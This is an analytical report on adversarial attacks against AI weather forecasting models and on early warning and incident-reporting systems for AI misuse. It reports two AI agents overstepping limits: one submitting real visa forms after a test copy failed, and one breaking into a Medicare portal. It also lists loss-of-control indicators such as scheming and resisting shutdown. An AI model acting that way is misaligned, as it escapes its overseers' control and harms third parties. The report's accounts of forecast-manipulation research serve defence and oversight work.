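Estimate = forecast + w × (reading − forecast), where w = F² / (F² + R²)

F and R are the typical errors of the short-term forecast and the reading. Suppose the forecast is 20°C with a typical error of 1°C, and a satellite reads 21°C with a typical error of 2°C. Then w is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, and the estimate is 20.2°C.

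A model then predicts how the weather will develop. A physical model solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. An AI model has learned, usually from about 40 years of past weather, how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another. Either kind can produce an ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts that show the range of possible outcomes.

Warnings of hurricanes, heatwaves and widespread flooding depend heavily on global forecasts because they have to go out days ahead. Tornado and flash flood warnings go out much closer to the event and rely more on radar and local gauges, so a corrupted global forecast would affect them less.

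### Where false data could enter

An attacker could interfere with a satellite, its transmissions or its ground station. They could also tamper with instruments on the ground or break into the centre that merges the data. A country could falsify readings from its own satellites. *Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds that outside data suppliers with weaker security are a risk. It cites a 2014 cyberattack on the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which compromised four websites and temporarily disrupted satellite images.

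A suspected case of tampering in 2026 was much cruder. On 15 April the temperature recorded at Charles de Gaulle airport suddenly rose above the temperature anywhere else in Paris, and an anonymous gambler who had bet on a high of 22°C won $21,398, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the French weather service inspected the station and complained to the police. The reading stood out because it didn't match other stations. A gambler needs only one false number, but moving a storm in a forecast means changing many numbers without making any of them look odd.

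### The GenCast study

GenCast, an AI model from Google, produces an ensemble of weather forecasts from the two most recent snapshots of the atmosphere. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, first released in April 2025) tested whether an attacker could make GenCast predict a false disaster or miss a real one.

The assumed attacker targets one region and has about as much influence over the data as control of one polar-orbiting satellite would give. Such a satellite scans the whole Earth roughly every 12 hours. The attacker knows everything about the model but not the latest state of the atmosphere, which can be predicted by running the model on earlier data. The attacker's changes to the data must look like ordinary measurement error and cannot shift the average reading.

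Imgrund and colleagues tried to make forecasts falsely predict heavy rain, violent winds and extreme heat at many places and times. They report that altering less than 0.1 per cent of the measurements was enough. If a hundred satellites supplied equal shares of 90 per cent of the data, each would supply 0.9 per cent, about nine times what the attacker needed. American agencies operate 49 of the contributing satellites, European ones 14 and Chinese ones 3.

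They also tried to hide a real disaster. Using data from 2005, they changed Hurricane Katrina's predicted path so that the storm appeared to miss New Orleans. People would still have seen a hurricane in the Gulf of Mexico, but a forecast like that could have left the city with hours or days less to prepare.

Finally, they examined whether a defender could detect the altered data under theoretically ideal conditions, and found a success rate below 3.1 per cent. This result counts against any defence that inspects only the model's input data, but a forecaster might still notice something wrong with the resulting forecast.

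### How much would survive a real weather centre

Imgrund and colleagues altered the merged picture of the atmosphere that the forecasting model starts from, not the raw satellite readings that feed into it. Altered readings would have to get through an operational centre's quality checks and data assimilation. The researchers kept their changes small to allow for these obstacles, but did not test whether that was enough. They measured one step of the threat chain, the model's response to a corrupted starting picture, and assumed that the attacker had completed the earlier steps.

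Assimilation would reduce the effect of a false reading. In the temperature example, an attacker would have to shift the satellite's reading by 0.5°C to shift the estimated temperature by 0.1°C. If ten equally accurate readings covered the same point, each would have a weight of about 0.07, and the attacker would have to shift one of them by 1.4°C. Even that is less than the satellite's typical error of 2°C, so a check for implausible values might well miss it.

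The attacker might find it harder to preserve the pattern of the changes than their size, because assimilation spreads the influence of each reading over neighbouring points and the attacker would have to predict how. The pattern matters because models can react far more to chosen changes than to random ones. Arif and colleagues note that random noise hardly affected the average forecast of FourCastNet, an AI model from Nvidia, although chosen changes misled it badly. If assimilation turned the attack into something close to random noise, it could lose much of its effect.

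Some models might still go wrong. In *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026), researchers added random noise to the starting data of six models. Microsoft's Aurora largely removed the noise, but the noise severely disturbed the forecasts of Google's GraphCast and of ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS).

The assumption that the attacker knows the whole model is realistic for ECMWF, which publishes the weights of its operational AI models. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) explain in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* that NOAA made its main global AI model by fine-tuning, or further training, one from Google DeepMind. An attacker who had only the DeepMind model would have to design an attack for that model and hope it also worked on NOAA's version.

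*Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction* (Pinnington, 2026) presents ECMWF's work on AI that forecasts directly from observations. This approach could make the attack easier in future because false readings would no longer have to get through a separate assimilation step, although the model might learn to discount odd readings itself.

The GenCast study is therefore strong evidence that the model has a weakness, but much weaker evidence that controlling one satellite would be enough to exploit it. A more convincing test would plant false readings in a copy of an operational system and run every stage from quality control to the final forecast. Few organisations other than the weather centres could do this.

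### FABLE and WAAPO

Two other studies from 2025 examined how precisely an attacker could control a false forecast. In *FABLE*, Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025) tried to change the forecast at chosen places without changing it elsewhere. Arif and colleagues developed WAAPO, a method intended to make a forecast match a false one that the attacker has written in advance.

| | GenCast study | FABLE | WAAPO |
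|---|---|---|---|
| Test material | GenCast, with places around the world | Daily rain and temperature at 1,320 points in North America | FourCastNet, with global historical data |
| Attacker's aim | Invent or hide an extreme event | Reach chosen values at chosen places | Match a chosen false forecast |
| How the changes avoid notice | They stay within ordinary measurement error | They stay close to the real data and keep its natural patterns | They are smooth and affect only one variable or region |

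Deng and colleagues found that changing a forecast conflicts with hiding the manipulation. An earlier method produced a convincing false forecast of heavy rain in Iowa but left visible disturbances in the data for other places. Their own method changed the forecast about as effectively while keeping the altered data closer to the original.

In one of Arif and colleagues' tests, the attack made a temperature forecast for 24 hours ahead look more like the conditions expected at 120 hours. They concede that this version, which could alter every variable everywhere, would be impractical because a meteorologist could easily spot it. Changes limited to temperature, or to South America, still altered the forecast substantially. *FABLE* suggests that an attacker might want to manipulate markets, because a false forecast of rain in a farming region could move crop prices. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream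 Weather Forecasting Models* (2025) is about changing the predicted tracks of tropical cyclones.

The studies used different methods, so the weakness is probably not unique to GenCast. But Deng's and Arif's teams, like the GenCast team, altered the model's input directly and assumed full knowledge of the model, so their results add no evidence that false satellite readings would survive assimilation.

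### Responses and defences in 2026

Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic (2026), in *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, are less alarmed. They wrote the white paper for the technology company Eviden, and two ECMWF employees were among its reviewers. They say that nobody has observed such attacks on operational systems, and that an attacker would need substantial expertise and sustained effort. This is a judgement rather than the result of a new experiment. The lack of known attacks is only mildly reassuring, because ECMWF's first AI model did not become operational until February 2025 and a well-hidden attack might look like an ordinary bad forecast.

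In May 2026 ECMWF upgraded the physical system that produces the starting data for its forecasts, which accidentally tested how AI models respond to altered starting data. *Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) compared several AI models on the old and new data over two months. The physical model's own forecasts improved. Two AI models were largely unaffected, but GraphCast, Aurora and the existing version of AIFS got worse. All three had been fine-tuned, which makes forecasts more accurate but also more sensitive to the exact starting data. Nobody was trying to mislead the models, so the loss of accuracy is weak evidence about attacks, but it suggests that a weather service may have to trade some accuracy for robustness.

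Mahendran and colleagues recommend monitoring the data for anomalies, red-teaming the systems, and adversarial training, in which a model trains on examples of manipulated data to learn to resist them. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* (2026) suggests that adversarial training would help only partly, because traffic models trained to resist one kind of attack were much less resistant to another. A program that looked for suspicious inputs did better than the strongest version of adversarial training in 13 of 15 comparisons, even against an attacker who knew how the program worked.

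The detection rate in the GenCast study, by contrast, was very low, perhaps because the false weather data stayed within ordinary noise. The false traffic data imitated congestion, which may give a detector a recognisable pattern to look for. Researchers would have to repeat the traffic experiment on a weather model to find out whether the defence works there too.

### Which services use AI

Weather services have already adopted AI on a large scale, but the leading ones still run physical models beside it. ECMWF began operating an AI ensemble of 51 forecasts alongside its physical model on 1 July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). It upgraded both systems on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026), and its *Newsletter No. 187* (2026) states that the aim is not to replace physical modelling. The German and Canadian weather services also have their own AI models.

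NOAA runs a single AI forecast, an AI ensemble, and a hybrid that combines AI with physics. It is still investing in physical models. CIRES's *NOAA weather forecasting hits key milestone with Rapid Refresh Forecast System debut* (2026) describes a regional system that NOAA introduced in November 2026. At the US National Hurricane Center, forecasters blend several AI and physical models and decide for themselves what to tell the public.

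### The case for waiting

Imgrund and colleagues advise weather services to delay large-scale deployment of AI models unless they can fully trust the underlying data sources. This condition would be hard to meet because the satellites that supply data belong to many countries, some of them rivals. Returning to physical models would remove the weaknesses specific to AI but not the danger of false data, since those models use the same satellites.

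Waiting to adopt AI models would also make forecasts worse. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports that NOAA's AI ensemble stayed skilful for 18 to 24 hours longer than its traditional one in early tests. ECMWF found gains of up to 20 per cent on some measures. In October 2026, conventional models initially forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head towards south-eastern Louisiana, while Google DeepMind's model correctly predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle (Meszaros, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026). One storm is weak evidence, but an extra day of reliable warning would help in almost every evacuation.

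The right choice depends on how often an attack would succeed and how much harm it would do. Suppose that AI forecasts prevent one unit of harm in each of 20 dangerous storms a year, and that a successful forgery causes 50 units. Waiting would be worthwhile only if forgeries succeeded more often than

20/50 = 0.4 times a year

or twice in five years. If a forgery caused 1,000 units of harm, one success in 50 years would be enough to justify waiting. The figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

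Weather services can use AI and physics models together. In NOAA's initial tests, a hybrid ensemble of the two consistently outperformed both the AI-only and the physics-only versions. Running both therefore seems better than delaying AI, because it improves the forecast and lets forecasters check the AI against the physics model.

### How cross-checks could limit the harm

Blending forecasts from several models limits the damage that false data in one model can do. If a forger moved a hurricane's predicted landfall by 300 km in one of five models, and forecasters gave all five equal weight, the average would move by only 60 km. This protection disappears if the same false data skews all five.

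Models at the same centre often share their starting data. ECMWF's AI ensemble starts from its physical system's estimate of the atmosphere, so false readings that survive assimilation reach both models. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) distinguishes physically plausible changes from those that exploit flaws in a model. The physical forecast should disagree with the AI forecast if the attack exploited a flaw in the AI model, but both could predict a storm if the altered data describe conditions that really would produce one. Forecasts from another centre with its own assimilation system would be a more independent check, although the two centres would still use many of the same satellites.

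Comparing satellites directly would expose a large error in one of them, but probably not changes no larger than ordinary noise. A forecasting centre could instead leave out one operator's satellite data, repeat the assimilation and rerun the forecast. If a predicted hurricane disappeared, forecasters would have a reason to examine that operator's readings. The readings could still be accurate, since one satellite may have had the only good view of a developing storm. Repeating the assimilation takes a lot of computing, so a centre might run this test only before a major evacuation.

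Time also works against the attacker. The Hurricane Center updates its forecasts every six hours during a storm, and a forged change that appeared in only one update would look like a sudden jump. To sustain it for two days, the attacker would have to corrupt the data for eight updates in a row. Even if each attempt had only a 3.1 per cent chance of detection, and the chances were independent, the probability of being caught at least once would be

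1 − (1 − 0.031)^8 ≈ 22 per cent

Human forecasters give the public some continuity when the models' forecasts jump, and they can wait for the next update to confirm a change before altering the warning. But forecasts also jump when nobody has manipulated them, and Michael Lowry, a hurricane expert whom Meszaros interviewed, says nobody knows why an AI model gets a particular forecast right or wrong. Forecasters also cannot discard a model just because it disagrees with the others. Early in the forecasts for Isaias, that would have meant ignoring the model that had the track right.

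## How an early warning system is built

To build an early warning system, people go through the steps of a scenario, work out what somebody could observe at each one, and agree in advance what each observation might mean, whom to tell and what should happen next. The observation could be a suspicious chatbot conversation, a gap in a nuclear store's records or a sudden jump in a hurricane forecast. Such signs are useful only if the person who sees them knows how to respond.

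### From a scenario to a response

Someone who wants to steal nuclear material has to learn about a site, get the material out and move it somewhere else. These steps may leave traces, such as questions about guards, a stock count that doesn't match the records, or a radiation alarm at a border. A good indicator comes from a step the thief cannot avoid and rarely has an innocent cause. Questions about nuclear power make a poor indicator because students and journalists ask them every day. Missing stock is a much better one, though a clerical error may still explain it.

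Indicators can go out of date. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated cyberattack as a sign of a well-resourced group. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes misuse of the company's Claude models, that sign is no longer reliable, because individuals with AI now run campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

Each indicator needs someone who can observe it. A site's operator can count its stock, customs officers can check cargo, and an AI company can see conversations with the models it hosts. If an attacker runs an open-weight model privately, nobody else can see the conversations, so the system also needs indicators from later in the threat chain.

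The threshold can be low if the response is cheap, such as having a person read a flagged conversation, but it should be higher if the response is to close a border. In tests of AI models, the threshold may be an amount of uplift. Several experts interviewed for *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for reporting dangerous AI abilities, warned that small gains can accumulate. Suppose that six successive models each raise an attacker's chance of success by 5 per cent over the previous model. None of them reaches a threshold of 10 per cent, but together they raise the chance by 34 per cent:

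1.05^6 ≈ 1.34

Testers can avoid this trap by comparing every new model with the same old one.

The observer also has to know whom to tell and by when, and the recipient needs the authority to act. Wasil and colleagues recommend that governments write a plan for each AI emergency they can foresee, specify what would trigger it, and hold regular drills to find its faults. They also want officials to interview AI companies' employees regularly and to place inspectors inside the companies, as nuclear regulators do at power plants. Agreeing on the response early is valuable because those it would hurt, such as a company that has to withdraw a model, will have strong reason to dispute the evidence later.

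### Indications and warning

Intelligence agencies track threats with a similar method called indications and warning. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies it to situations in which an AI system departs from its authorised limits and its operators can no longer stop it or undo the results. An indicator is a behaviour that would in theory signal the danger, and an indication is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred.

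The paper proposes seven indicators. Five concern what a system might do: scheming, manipulating people, deceiving them, resisting shutdown or correction, and acquiring resources without permission. The others are pursuing the wrong goal in unfamiliar situations and gradually drifting away from intended behaviour. Observers then place the evidence on a scale:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or real use |
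| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns of incidents across different uses |
| 4 | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections do not work, and large-scale harm is hard to contain |

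According to the paper, all seven indicators have already appeared in experiments, academic research and products in use, which suggests that the world has reached at least level 2. The Institute for Security and Technology leaves specific countermeasures to later publications, so the scale describes a danger but does not yet include a response for each level.

The distinction between indicators and indications applies well to misuse. The possibility that a smuggler could use a chatbot to plan a theft is an indicator, and a company that catches someone doing so has an indication. Keeping the two separate prevents a frightening possibility from being treated as fact as it passes from one briefing to the next.

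The levels carry over less well to misuse. They rise as incidents accumulate, because the Institute for Security and Technology expects loss of control to emerge gradually, but the first AI-assisted theft of weapons-usable material could also be the worst. It would make more sense to base the level on how far a single attempt has got, with a suspicious question near the bottom of the scale and missing material near the top. Human attackers may also study a published list of indicators and avoid them, which is a reason to keep some indicators secret.

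### Four sources of warning

Testing can give the earliest warning, before anyone outside the company has used a model. If a new model gives much better help with planning a theft of nuclear material than its predecessors did, the company can delay its release, and the operators of nuclear sites can review their defences. But testing can't show who wants to steal the material, or when.

Suspicious use of a released model is closer to an actual attempt. Anthropic built a nuclear classifier with the NNSA to detect such use. Companies can sometimes learn a great deal from suspicious use. Anthropic followed one espionage operation, which it links to Russia, closely enough to identify more than 20 organisations that the attackers had targeted. It shares such findings with the authorities where it considers this appropriate, so whether they are warned depends partly on its judgement.

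Reported incidents can expose a weakness before it causes serious harm. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Anthropic's models filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode itself. Nobody had misused the model, but someone who wanted to flood a government office with false reports might try to exploit the same weakness.

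Events in the world can reveal an attack regardless of which AI model the attacker used, or whether they used AI at all. Examples include trafficking in nuclear material, a river gauge whose readings don't match those of nearby gauges, and unexplained particles in the upper atmosphere. Such signs tend to come late, and most have harmless causes.

In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), Jen Easterly, who led the US cybersecurity agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, proposes that a council of AI companies and security officials meet weekly to put these signs together. The council would examine incidents, near misses and new abilities, and ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was. One senior White House official would receive its assessment and have the authority to order tests or start an emergency response.

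Making a single official accountable is a good idea, because when a warning goes to everyone, no one may be responsible for handling it. The council's question is riskier, because people who look for the most dangerous story every week will usually find one, and a vivid story can seem more probable than it is. Easterly's plan partly guards against this by requiring the council to set out the evidence for and against each scenario.

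### Warning of conflict over the climate

Existing systems for predicting conflict could supply some of the climate warnings. The Water, Peace and Security partnership, which Kim and Boulanin include in their survey for SIPRI, combines water, social and economic data to forecast where violence may break out in the next twelve months. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network, also in the survey, watches for severe food shortages. Aid agencies and governments can use such forecasts to send food or mediators before a dispute becomes violent.

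The places most exposed to climate change often have the least data, especially if they are already suffering from conflict. Kim and Boulanin suggest that AI could help by extracting information from satellite images and social media. They are more cautious about using AI to track grievances, partly because people who don't use social media would be missing from the results.

A system that uses social media posts can also be manipulated. Someone who used AI to create thousands of angry posts about a dam could trigger a false warning of conflict, or hide a real dispute among invented ones. Analysts could compare the posts with food prices, satellite images of crops and reports from people in the area, which are harder to fake together.

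Predicting when violence will start is much harder than tracking the conditions that make it likely. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) found no AI system that could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. Such events are rare, data on them is inconsistent, and they depend heavily on individuals. The Arab Spring followed the self-immolation of one fruit seller, which no model of drought or food prices could have foreseen. Balakrishnan and colleagues see more promise in using AI to track risk indicators and to work out what might happen immediately after a shock.

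How easily covert solar geoengineering can be detected depends partly on its scale. Satellites already observe the plumes of large volcanic eruptions, and a programme big enough to cool the planet noticeably would have to put a comparable haze into the stratosphere and keep replacing it. A small test could easily escape notice. The New York Times reported in November 2024 that the US agency NOAA and its partners were sending up balloons from several parts of the world with instruments that count particles in the stratosphere.

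Balloon readings do not show who released the particles. Investigators would first have to rule out volcanoes and smoke from large wildfires, then trace the winds backwards and look for flights that could have released the particles. A falsely accused government could also defend itself much more easily if independent scientists had measured the stratosphere every month and found nothing unusual.

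### A clearing house for dangerous abilities

An AI company that discovers a dangerous ability in its model may not know which government agency to tell. *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, by Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, proposes that the US Congress assign reports of such discoveries to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. Developers of advanced models would have to report their test findings to the bureau, which would sort the reports and pass them to agencies that could act. The aim is to give those agencies as much time as possible before the public or an attacker learns of the ability.

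*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* sets out a fuller version, based on interviews with 66 experts. It covers "dual-use" abilities, which could serve attackers or defenders, and has three roles:

- Finders discover the ability. They may be developers, outside testers, independent researchers or government evaluators, and employees could report concerns through a protected channel.
- A coordinator checks and sorts the reports. The proposal compares several possible homes for this office, including the Bureau of Industry and Security, CISA and the Department of Energy.
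- Defenders act on the reports. They include government agencies, AI companies and others with relevant powers, such as cloud providers that can refuse to run a model.

The NNSA might lead the working group on nuclear weapons, and the most severe cases would go to the president and the National Security Council. Other suggested groups would cover chemical weapons, biological weapons, hacking, deception and loss of control. None is specifically for climate security, so a model that was unusually good at faking evidence of geoengineering would presumably be referred to the deception group, whose members might know nothing about atmospheric science.

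The coordinator would need about 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. This is cheap compared with the harm at stake, but the estimate assumes most reports would come from five to ten companies. A vague definition of "dangerous" could greatly increase the number of reports, because companies would report everything to avoid blame.

Some finders would have reasons to stay silent. Companies worry about leaks of trade secrets and damage to their reputations. A tester who gets a model to produce classified information about nuclear weapons might break the law by receiving it. The proposal therefore calls for legally protecting finders and requiring developers to report.

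The idea comes from cybersecurity, where a researcher tells a software company about a flaw privately so that the company can fix it before attackers learn of it. In nuclear security there may be no equivalent fix. Once an open-weight model can help plan a theft of nuclear material, nobody can recall the copies, so the useful response is to guard the material better. According to the proposal itself, early warning works only if hostile groups either don't know about the ability or cannot get a model that has it.

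### What governments have enacted

As of December 2026, the United States had no federal law establishing such a clearing house. In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring quarterly reports from companies that planned to train advanced models or acquire large computing clusters (Winston & Strawn, *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports*, 2024). President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025. A bill that would require developers to report dangerous abilities was introduced in the House in June 2026 (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). Committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

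The White House has moved faster, though with less legal force. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications in October, a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer reports that the task force put a senior defence official in charge of designing the disclosure process and that three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on preparing for incidents.

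California, New York and Illinois have passed binding laws that include incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. California's law, SB 53, generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in implementing the law to influence AI governance well beyond the state.

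New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that the catastrophic risks the Act covers include expert-level help with making or releasing a nuclear weapon. But the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it results in death or injury, which is too late for an early warning. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, which protects sensitive details but prevents outside researchers from learning which indicators came before an incident.

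The European Union's AI Act has similar limits. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The definition mainly covers harm that has already occurred, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, although developers must also assess their models for large-scale risks.

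In late 2026, Australia was still deciding whether to make AI incident reporting mandatory. On 10 November its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the Medicare breach, including one to "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) overstates that recommendation in its title.

### The cryptography disclosure

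Two AI companies and the US government handled a threat to computer security roughly as the clearing-house proposal intended. Anthropic and OpenAI were each testing unreleased models when they found mathematical weaknesses in part of the cryptography that keeps online data secure. The government announced the discoveries on 2 December 2026. In a joint statement three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that they had told the government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Neither company has published its methods, and both have restricted access to the findings.

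Defenders also had a response ready, because new cryptographic standards without these weaknesses already existed. The government could tell organisations to adopt them sooner, and both companies brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027. A warning about nuclear misuse would be harder to act on, because strengthening defences at hundreds of sites takes money, guards and building work.

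The public announcement went less smoothly. On 2 December three federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate notice from the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Both could be true, since a weakness can be serious even if nobody can exploit it immediately. But *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting warnings rattled markets. In a nuclear crisis, confusing "serious" with "immediate" could do far more damage, so agencies should agree on the wording before they publish.

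It is encouraging that Anthropic and OpenAI chose to cooperate in this case, but that doesn't show what a company would do if reporting threatened its main product. Both companies are also withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders cannot check their claim that they reported promptly.

### The Medicare breach

The reporting of an AI incident went badly wrong in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. The agent was acting on its own, so this was not a case of misuse, but a warning about misuse might have to go through the same reporting channels.

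OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing past training and test runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after that. The whole process took

54 + 29 + 9 = 92 days

More than half of that time passed before OpenAI recorded the breach. A rule requiring a report within 72 hours of discovery would have cut the middle delay from 29 days to 3, but the total would still have been 66 days. Legal deadlines therefore need to be combined with monitoring, because a company cannot report a breach it has not noticed. New York's law might not have shortened even the middle delay, since nobody died or was injured.

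The choice of recipient caused further delay. OpenAI emailed an inbox for public reports of security flaws, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone at Services Australia looked at the email. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that staff checked the inbox once a day, and that the agency did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. A phone line staffed at all hours would have avoided much of this delay.

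OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating so it could give a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer told a parliamentary inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). A rule could remove the conflict between speed and detail by requiring a few lines within hours and a full account later.

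The breach would also be hard to classify on the Institute for Security and Technology's scale. The agent was part of an internal evaluation, which suggests level 1, but it broke into a real government system, which suggests level 2 or higher. People who use such a scale should decide in advance how to treat cases like this, or they may lose time arguing about the level during an emergency.

### What is missing from Anthropic's threat report

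Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its seven areas are hacking, surveillance, influence operations, fraud, biological misuse, work on conventional weapons, and distillation, which here means illicitly using a model's answers to train another model. The list does not include nuclear or climate misuse.

This is weak evidence that nobody tried. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases and says that they are not typical. It could have missed an attempt, or passed a nuclear case to the authorities and kept it out of the report. Attackers may also have used another company's model or run an open-weight one. Suppose there was a 10 per cent chance that someone seriously tried to misuse Claude for nuclear purposes in this period. If so, Anthropic had an invented 50 per cent chance of noticing and, having noticed,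 a 40 per cent chance of publishing the case. An attempt would then have had a 20 per cent chance of appearing in the report and an 80 per cent chance of being absent. After reading a report with no such case, the probability of an attempt would be

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.08

The reader's estimate should fall only from 10 to about 8 per cent. The absence would justify a larger drop if Anthropic stated how much of its traffic it had searched for nuclear misuse, that the search had continued throughout the period, and that it would have published anything it found.

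The way cases are labelled may partly explain the gap on climate. Anthropic sorts cases mostly by what the attacker was doing, so it would probably label a campaign that blamed a neighbouring country for a flood as an influence operation. Companies could make such cases easier to find by also recording the subject of each campaign.

### Two worked examples

The table below applies the whole method to two scenarios. In one, a criminal group uses a chatbot to plan the theft of nuclear material. In the other, someone uses AI-made videos to blame an upstream country for a flood. The thresholds are invented, and a real system would need to adjust them using drills and past data.

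| Scenario | Indicator | Observer | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear theft | Questions about one site's security | AI company | A reviewer confirms three worrying conversations from one account in a week | Suspend the account and call the national contact point the same day |
| Nuclear theft | Strangers approach employees about their work | Site security | Two similar reports in a month | Tell the police and brief all staff |
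| Nuclear theft | A stock count does not match the records | Site operator | A recount within 24 hours does not explain the gap | Secure the store and tell the regulator immediately |
| Nuclear theft | A radiation alarm at a border | Customs officers | The declared cargo does not explain the alarm | Hold the vehicle and call nuclear specialists |
| Flood accusation | A video shows a dam opening | Fact-checkers and social media companies | 100,000 views in six hours with no confirmed source | Ask the dam's operator and check satellite images |
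| Flood accusation | River measurements contradict the video | Water agencies in both countries | Two independent gauges disagree with it | Publish the measurements together |
| Flood accusation | A minister repeats the accusation | Foreign ministries | One public statement | Use the direct line between the governments within an hour |
| Flood accusation | Troops move towards the border | Both governments and outside monitors | Any unannounced movement within three days of the accusation | Leaders talk directly and invite neutral observers |

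The rows run roughly from early to late. Early indicators leave more time but are easier to explain away, so the responses to them are mild. By the time a radiation alarm sounds or troops move, only a few hours may remain. A group that planned its theft with an open-weight model would never trigger the indicator in the first row, but it would still have to get past the stock count. The system can therefore work even if nobody learns that AI was involved.

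Two weak signs together can be much stronger than either alone. Suppose that harmless discrepancies in the stock last longer than a day in one month out of 20, and that harmless approaches to staff reach their threshold equally often. If they are independent, both will occur in the same month by chance only about once in 33 years:

1/20 × 1/20 = 1/400 months

But the operator might leave the discrepancy to the accounts department while site security reports the approaches to the police, and the AI company would know about neither. Someone has to receive all three kinds of report, including those just below their own thresholds, to notice that they concern the same site.

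## Why warnings fail

Someone who receives every report about a nuclear site or a river still has to decide which ones to believe. When the danger is rare, most alarms will be false even if the detector is very good. Pavel Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reports that American missile warning centres held 1,500 to 2,000 conference calls a year about possible threats in 1979 and 1980. Staff judged that fewer than 100 a year concerned a possible threat to North America, and none of the calls was prompted by an actual attack.

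### Rare events and Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real. In words, it is the number of real dangers that set off the alarm, divided by everything that sets it off. In symbols, with D for a dangerous conversation and F for a flagged one:

P(D given F) = P(F given D) × P(D) / [P(F given D) × P(D) + P(F given not D) × P(not D)]

P(D) is the base rate. Take an invented company that screens 10 million conversations, 10 of them dangerous. Its classifier catches 95 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It therefore raises about 10,000 false alarms for nine or ten real ones, and the chance that a flagged conversation is dangerous is

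(0.95 × 10) / (0.95 × 10 + 0.001 × 9,999,990) ≈ 0.00095

or about one in 1,050. A flag multiplies the odds of danger by 950, but those odds start at a million to one against. Accuracy is no help in judging such a classifier. This one labels 99.9 per cent of conversations correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would be right 99.9999 per cent of the time.

At five minutes each, the flagged conversations would take one person about 21 working weeks to read. Suppose that a second program rereads them first, keeping 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and 1 per cent of the harmless ones:

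| Stage | Dangerous | Harmless | Chance that one picked at random is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 10 | 9,999,990 | 0.0001% |
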